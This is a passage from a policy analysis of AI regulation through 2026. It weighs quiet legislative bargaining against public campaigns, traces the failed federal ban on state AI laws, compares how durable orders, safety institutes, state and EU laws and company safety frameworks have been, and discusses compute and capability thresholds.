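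The two sides disagree mainly about a pair of odds. Let $p_q$ be the chance of getting a law through quiet bargaining and $v_q$ how much good that law would do on average, with $p_l$ and $v_l$ the same quantities for a loud public campaign. Quiet bargaining is the better strategy if

$$p_q v_q > p_l v_l$$

Suppose quiet bargaining has a 20 per cent chance of producing a law worth 10 units, so its expected value is 2. A public campaign has a 60 per cent chance of producing a law, but that law is equally likely to be worth 8 units or to do 4 units of harm. The law's average value is therefore 2, and the campaign's expected value is 1.2. If the industry can reduce quiet bargaining's chance of success to 5 per cent, its expected value falls to 0.5 and the campaign becomes the better option. Leicht is more optimistic than the mobilisers about the chance that quiet bargaining produces a law ($p_q$)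 and more pessimistic about the value of a law produced by a public campaign ($v_l$).

### How the federal ban on state AI laws failed

The best available test of how much voters care about AI risk is the attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republican leaders had put it in the same tax bill that ended the clean energy credits. Few people noticed the clause, and some members voted for the bill without knowing it was there. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about it and would have opposed the bill because of it.

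The Senate took longer, which gave opponents time to publicise the clause. The opponents included Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties, child safety groups and musicians who wanted to protect their voices from imitation. Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money to keep it in the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

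Supporters tried again that autumn, hoping to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) reported that opposition was growing among conservative family groups and religious voters as well as Democrats. The attempt failed, and Leicht concluded that a single influential legislator could easily block any similar effort.

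The mobilisers can fairly claim that publicity mattered. The ban passed when it was an obscure clause in a huge bill but failed after its opponents made it notorious, much as Culpepper's theory predicts. Quiet bargaining among party leaders would probably have let it through.

But the publicity did not come from a mass movement. AI was such a minor issue in 2025 that Navigator did not add it to its list of issues until May 2026. Those who defeated the ban were mostly organised groups and state officials, who had their own powers to protect. So the case shows that advocates can win by alerting the right people, but it is much weaker evidence of the value of making AI a leading issue for voters.

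It also fits Leicht's claim that loud coalitions are better at stopping things than at designing them. The ban's opponents ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear human extinction, and they only had to agree that they disliked it. Leicht observes that they began to divide as soon as the question became what Congress should do instead. The Democrats who won in November have a similar problem. They agree on the need for guardrails but differ on licensing, liability and taxation, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

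Public opposition had limits even as a way to block policy. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, without needing a vote in Congress. The order could not cancel those laws itself, but it told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, describes it as a challenge to the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states. In 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a national framework that would displace much state regulation, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026). National Law Review considers preemption by Congress far less likely since the election, but the order and the Justice Department's task force remain in place.

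Quiet bargaining has not yet produced a federal success to offset these defeats. Congress passed no general safety law for frontier models during the years when few voters were paying attention. The White House accord of autumn 2026 committed the companies to independent auditors, but Reuters notes that it sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. This record counts against an optimistic estimate of $p_q$. It is weaker evidence against Leicht's position than it looks, because neither side had really tried the compromise he recommends. Many advocates were trying to raise salience during the same period, and the industry was spending heavily to resist them.

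The next test of the claim that attention ruins precision in policy will come soon. Leicht expected a short policy window after the midterms, before candidates for the 2028 presidential election have more to gain from fighting over AI than from settling it. If Congress passes a careful law in 2027 while AI is prominent, that would be evidence against the claim, while a symbolic law or a long argument about data centres that ends in a veto would support it.

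### Is it democratic to keep an issue quiet?

One objection to avoiding public attention is that if AI could endanger everyone, everyone has a claim to be heard about how much danger to accept. Many of the specialists who would negotiate on the public's behalf also have careers or investments in the industry. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reported in September that half of voters thought the technology was moving too fast; those voters have not agreed to let specialists decide for them.

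Leicht admits that the strategy would delay part of the public's say. He answers that the public would still have the final word, because voters elect representatives to work on problems during their terms and can then judge what they have done. Politicians are only beginning to understand advanced AI, so he would give them a calmer period to produce something, at least until the run-up to the next presidential election.

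This is a good defence of ordinary legislative work. Congress writes most laws without a national campaign about each one, and few people consider that undemocratic. A law requiring safety tests, even if passed without publicity, would also give most voters what they say they want. A public campaign doesn't necessarily let people decide for themselves either. Campaigners choose their messages by testing what moves an audience, and the most effective message may be about jobs even when the bill is about something else.

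The defence is weaker for another part of Leicht's plan, his suggestion that the industry and its critics could coordinate their political spending to keep politicians from raising certain AI issues at all. This goes beyond giving representatives time to work, because two groups of wealthy donors would be paying to keep a subject out of elections. Voters cannot judge a record that both sides have an interest in not mentioning. Judging representatives after the event also works only if mistakes can be put right, and the next election would be too late to undo permanent harm from a badly regulated model.

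Negotiators can reduce the problem without seeking publicity if they hold public hearings and publish a draft before any vote. This would not make AI a leading election issue, but it would let journalists, unions and critics outside the industry find the clauses that matter to them, as opponents of the proposed ban on state AI laws did in the Senate. It could also make the law more durable, because rules that delay popular AI products may lose support, as Britain's climate targets did, if people first hear about the rules when a product fails to arrive.

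## Which AI commitments have lasted

Governments and companies made the first serious commitments to restrain frontier AI in 2023, and have since revoked, renamed, postponed or rewritten most of them. Some were based on presidential orders, others on a company's own promise or on an EU law. Their histories suggest what makes a commitment last and who can end it.

### Orders that one person can cancel

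An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government and needs no vote in Congress. In October 2023 President Biden signed one that required AI developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025. This signalled a lighter approach to regulation, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*.

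Trump lost almost nothing by revoking the order. Republicans had promised in their platform to revoke it, and no company had built anything that depended on it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation that would have made the reports routine, but it never finalized the regulation. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish its reasons and invite comments before withdrawing one.

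Trump's own orders are just as easy to cancel, and they have been slow to take effect. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. It also barred states with such laws from some federal broadband money. Five months later, the Justice Department had set up a task force, but the Commerce Department's review had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

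In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing because Trump feared the order would weaken America's lead over China, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. The final text rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence. Officials finished the detailed testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers can legally refuse to take part, and until officials publish the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether participants are following it.

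### Two institutes that began alike

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Neither institute has its own statute, and each belongs to a government department, so a British minister or the US commerce secretary could close it without asking the legislature. Both countries elected a different party in 2024, and both governments removed the word "safety" from their institute's name in 2025.

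The British institute has grown. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a mandate that now covers attacks using AI as well as the safety of the models, and the institute still tests models before and after release. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The chancellor announced another £120 million for it in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

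The American institute has struggled. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

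The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that the administration recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that working closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money.

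Putting the centre into law would help with only some of these problems. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the centre on their own. But a president could still leave it without a director, and the centre would reliably publish its findings only if the law required it to.

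The British institute's main weakness is that it depends on companies, and on another government, for access to the models it tests. Without that access it can do little, however well funded it is. In September 2026 the institute revealed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The next month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

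A British law could oblige companies to provide access. By March 2026 the government had not even held a consultation on the law Labour promised in 2024, a delay that Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) criticises. Narayan promised in October 2026 to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the government's plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

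### State laws that shrank before they passed

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law. The bill would have required independent audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, a narrower bill based on disclosure. Legislators dropped a plan for audits from SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

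SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and protect employees who report dangers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

New York narrowed its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* also lists a yearly independent audit among the original duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amended version in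 March 2026.

New York's final RAISE Act mainly requires disclosure. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same thresholds as in California's law. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the amended law covers risks to more than 50 people, where the earlier text required 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

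Under New York's RAISE Act, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a fully covered company, so the law relies more on publicity than on punishment. It does not take effect until January 2027, but some people already have an interest in defending it. New York has set up an office to run it and a university centre to evaluate models, backed by $55 million in donations and capital (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general added an AI enforcement unit.

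Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law after facing both federal pressure and doubts within the state. The law dealt with discrimination by automated systems, not frontier risks. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Pillsbury (2026). In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The privacy group EPIC says the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit may only have hastened a change that was coming anyway, since Polis had been uneasy about the original law from the start and the legislature had already delayed it once.

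Other states still passed AI laws. Illinois passed a frontier AI law that requires independent audits, a provision California and New York had given up. The law takes effect at the start of 2027. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though a technology trade group had asked for a veto.

### What Congress might do to state laws

Congress had not overridden any of these laws by early December 2026. The framework the White House proposed in March would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI but still let them protect children, prevent fraud and decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

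In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have frozen state rules on AI development. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The American testing centre would have received $300 million over three years, ten times its present funding. Both the freeze and the developers' duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

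In July, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won Congress, Trahan began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

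Trahan's version would protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act only where they are stricter than federal law, which may be hard to judge. Suppose the federal law requires audits and a report within 15 days, while a state law requires a report within 72 hours but no audits. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

### Europe keeps its rules and moves the dates

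The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

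The EU postponed a different set of duties, which apply to "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and policing. Most of them were due in August 2026. In June 2026 the EU moved the date to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to Pala (2026) in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. The law that made this change also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

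The Commission said it needed the time because the technical standards were not ready. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that American and European companies had also lobbied for easier rules. Both explanations are probably true, since a company cannot easily show that it meets a standard that has not been written. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) that the EU only gave itself more time.

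A sudden repeal of the Act is very unlikely because it would need a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states. But they needed only seven months to postpone the high-risk rules through the same procedure, so it protects the Act much less when all three institutions want a change.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. A framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place before a model develops those abilities.

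The frameworks have survived, but some of the promises in them have weakened. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it replaced that promise with a more conditional one. Both companies could weaken their promises without outside approval, and competition gave them a reason to.

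SB 53 has made it harder for large AI developers to hide changes to their safety commitments. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law lets companies decide what to promise, so a developer can still weaken its commitments if it explains why.

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Companies that train frontier models are to monitor those models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to receive the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust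 Internal Control'* (2026) reports.

Trump called the tech companies' accord to "self-police" AI development "morally binding" and promised to appoint somebody to oversee it. Some of its measures were already company practice or repeated earlier promises (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company that left would face some embarrassment and might anger a president who influences its government contracts. The accord's text also mentions turning its four measures into law one day, which may prove more useful than the promises themselves.

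### How each commitment has fared

| Commitment | What holds it in place | Who could end it, and at what cost | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on AI, 2023 | President's signature | Any president, at almost no cost | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US order against state AI laws, 2025 | President's signature | Any president, though its supporters in the industry would object | In force, only partly carried out |
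| US order on voluntary testing, 2026 | President's signature and companies' consent | Any president; a company can simply decline | In force, with its framework unpublished in September |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | A department's decision and yearly funds | The commerce secretary or Congress, at little cost | Renamed twice and weakened |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision and funding | Ministers, who would lose influence and expertise | Renamed and strengthened, but access is insecure |
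| California's SB 53 | State law | The state legislature and governor, or Congress, after a public fight | Kept |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law | As in California | Weakened before it takes effect |
| Colorado's AI Act | State law | As in California | Replaced by a weaker law |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | EU law | Commission, Parliament and member states together, after long negotiations | Kept |
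| EU duties for high-risk uses | EU law | As above | Postponed by up to 16 months |
| Company safety frameworks | Company policy, and now partly state law | The company can rewrite its promises if it explains why | Kept, with some promises weakened |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six signatures | Any company, at the price of embarrassment | Too recent to judge |

### What best explains survival?

Legal form explains fairly well which commitments still exist. The 2023 order ended as soon as one person chose to revoke it, while every frontier law in the table remains law. But legal form has not protected laws from being weakened. New York's lost several of its strongest duties in the nine months between its first passage and the final signature. Legal form also doesn't explain why one institute without a statute has prospered while another has declined.

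Both institutes adopted the framing of AI as a matter of national security, so it cannot explain that difference either. It may explain why the American institute still exists, since Trump immediately cancelled Biden's order but kept the institute that Biden's administration had created. The framing also helped to produce the testing order of June 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown a remarkable ability to find and exploit software flaws, which alarmed officials who had little interest in AI safety generally.

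That support came with drawbacks, because the new testing regime focuses on cyberattacks and uses classified tests. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Organised interests best explain what the surviving commitments contain. Most of the proposals dropped in California, New York and the federal government would have let outsiders inspect a company closely or delay a release: audits, the ban on unsafe releases, and 60 of the 90 days of early access proposed for the government. The duties to publish a framework and report incidents survived, and the leading developers were already publishing frameworks. Illinois is an exception because it passed an audit requirement.

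Industry support has been less decisive than industry opposition. OpenAI has called for compulsory testing by the American centre. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this partly to self-interest, since large companies can afford the tests more easily. OpenAI also asked for more money for the centre, but its funding is still $10 million. The British institute's advantage may simply be that its government wants it. Britain has few leading developers to protect, and the institute gives it a say in an industry based mostly elsewhere.

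All of this rests on a very short record. The EU's Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have existed for about four and a half years between them, and nobody has repealed any of them. If each law had the same chance $r$ of repeal every year, the highest value that would still give a 5 per cent chance of this result satisfies

$$(1-r)^{4.5} = 0.05$$

which makes $r$ about 49 per cent. So the laws could be close to a coin toss away from repeal every year and still have this record by luck. Colorado's replacement would make the record worse. Neither California nor New York has changed its governing party since passing its law, and legislators removed much of what a hostile successor would have wanted to repeal.

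### The case against binding rules

Trump describes AI as a winner-take-all race with China. On this view, a rule that binds only American companies helps China. The administration also objects to what David Sacks called a "patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" (quoted in Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). It is sceptical, too, of detailed rules whose benefits are unclear, which is a serious objection when nobody knows what next year's models will do. A voluntary arrangement can be changed in weeks, much faster than a bad law that may stay in force for years.

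How much a rule would help China depends on whether it delays the release of models or slows their development. Let $L$ be America's lead in months, $d$ the delay before each release and $s$ the share by which the rule slows development. After $t$ months, the lead is

$$L - d - st$$

A 30-day review would cut a six-month lead to five months but no further, because companies keep working on the next model during the review. A rule that slowed development by 10 per cent would eliminate the remaining five months in about four years. The formula assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down, but they learn from released American models, so delaying those releases would slow them too.

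The argument about China is therefore weak against reporting duties and short reviews, but much stronger against limits on development that China does not share, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period. Cooperation is still possible. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, although Trump said a few days later that he did not want to cooperate too much.

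The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weaker for frontier developers than for other companies. New York copied California's thresholds, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day limit. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is expected tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what rules for a handful of frontier companies would cost.

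Uncertainty is a good reason to keep detailed technical requirements out of a statute, but not to leave reporting voluntary, because officials who do not know how dangerous a model is have a greater need to hear when something goes wrong. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that governments should rely so heavily on companies to police themselves after this year's hacking incidents. Voluntary caution does sometimes work, as when OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. But OpenAI alone made that decision, and a company with less money or closer rivals might have decided differently.

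### Rules that can keep up with the technology

Most frontier laws use computing power to decide which models they cover, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ the number of pieces of text, or tokens, used to train it. A model with one trillion values trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about $1.02 \times 10^{26}$ operations, just over the American threshold.

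Biden's threshold of $10^{26}$ has outlasted the order that introduced it, and now appears in the laws of California and New York and in the FRONTIER Act. But it becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that barely crosses the threshold today could be matched in three years by one that used an eighth as much and was not covered by the law.

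A capability threshold avoids this because it is based on what a model can do. The June 2026 order directs agencies to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, and a model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). But developers have to build a model before anyone can test it. A law could combine the two measures by using computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need stronger safeguards.

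The threshold also has to leave room for progress between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of $D^*$, scores rise by $g$ points a month, and tests take place every $k$ months. To catch the danger in time, stronger safeguards must begin at a score no higher than

$$T = D^* - gk$$

If the danger level is 80 and scores rise by 3 points a month, testing every six months requires a threshold of 62, while quarterly testing allows one of 71. More frequent testing therefore lets a law leave more models unrestricted. Because abilities can jump suddenly, a sensible threshold would be lower than these figures. In its current guidance, New York asks large developers for quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

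Scheduled reviews differ in who can act on them. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them. In Europe, the Commission can change the computing threshold itself unless the Parliament or the member states object. This is quicker, but it also lets the Commission raise the threshold without a new law.

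An expiry date forces a review by threatening to end the law, so it favours whoever gains when legislators do nothing. Under the June 2026 draft in Congress, both the audits and the freeze on state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress acted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a freeze of that length because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Congress could let the freeze expire automatically but keep the audits until it passes something better. States would then regain their powers on time, and nobody could end the audits by blocking a vote.

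Some duties begin only when a particular event occurs, such as a safety incident that a developer must report or a test score that requires tighter security. These should be easier to pass, because companies have to do little until the event happens and may believe it never will. Once it happens, companies have a new reason to resist. Time inconsistency also returns, because a government that promised strict action may now prefer to decide that the event falls just short of the definition.

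The EU nearly adopted a trigger of this kind for its high-risk rules. The Commission proposed that the rules apply once it had confirmed that the technical standards were ready, and no later than fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. The Parliament and the member states kept those dates and removed the trigger, so companies now know when the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. A rule on dangerous abilities could set a similar deadline. If a developer or a testing agency had not completed the required test by then, the stronger safeguards would apply until it did.
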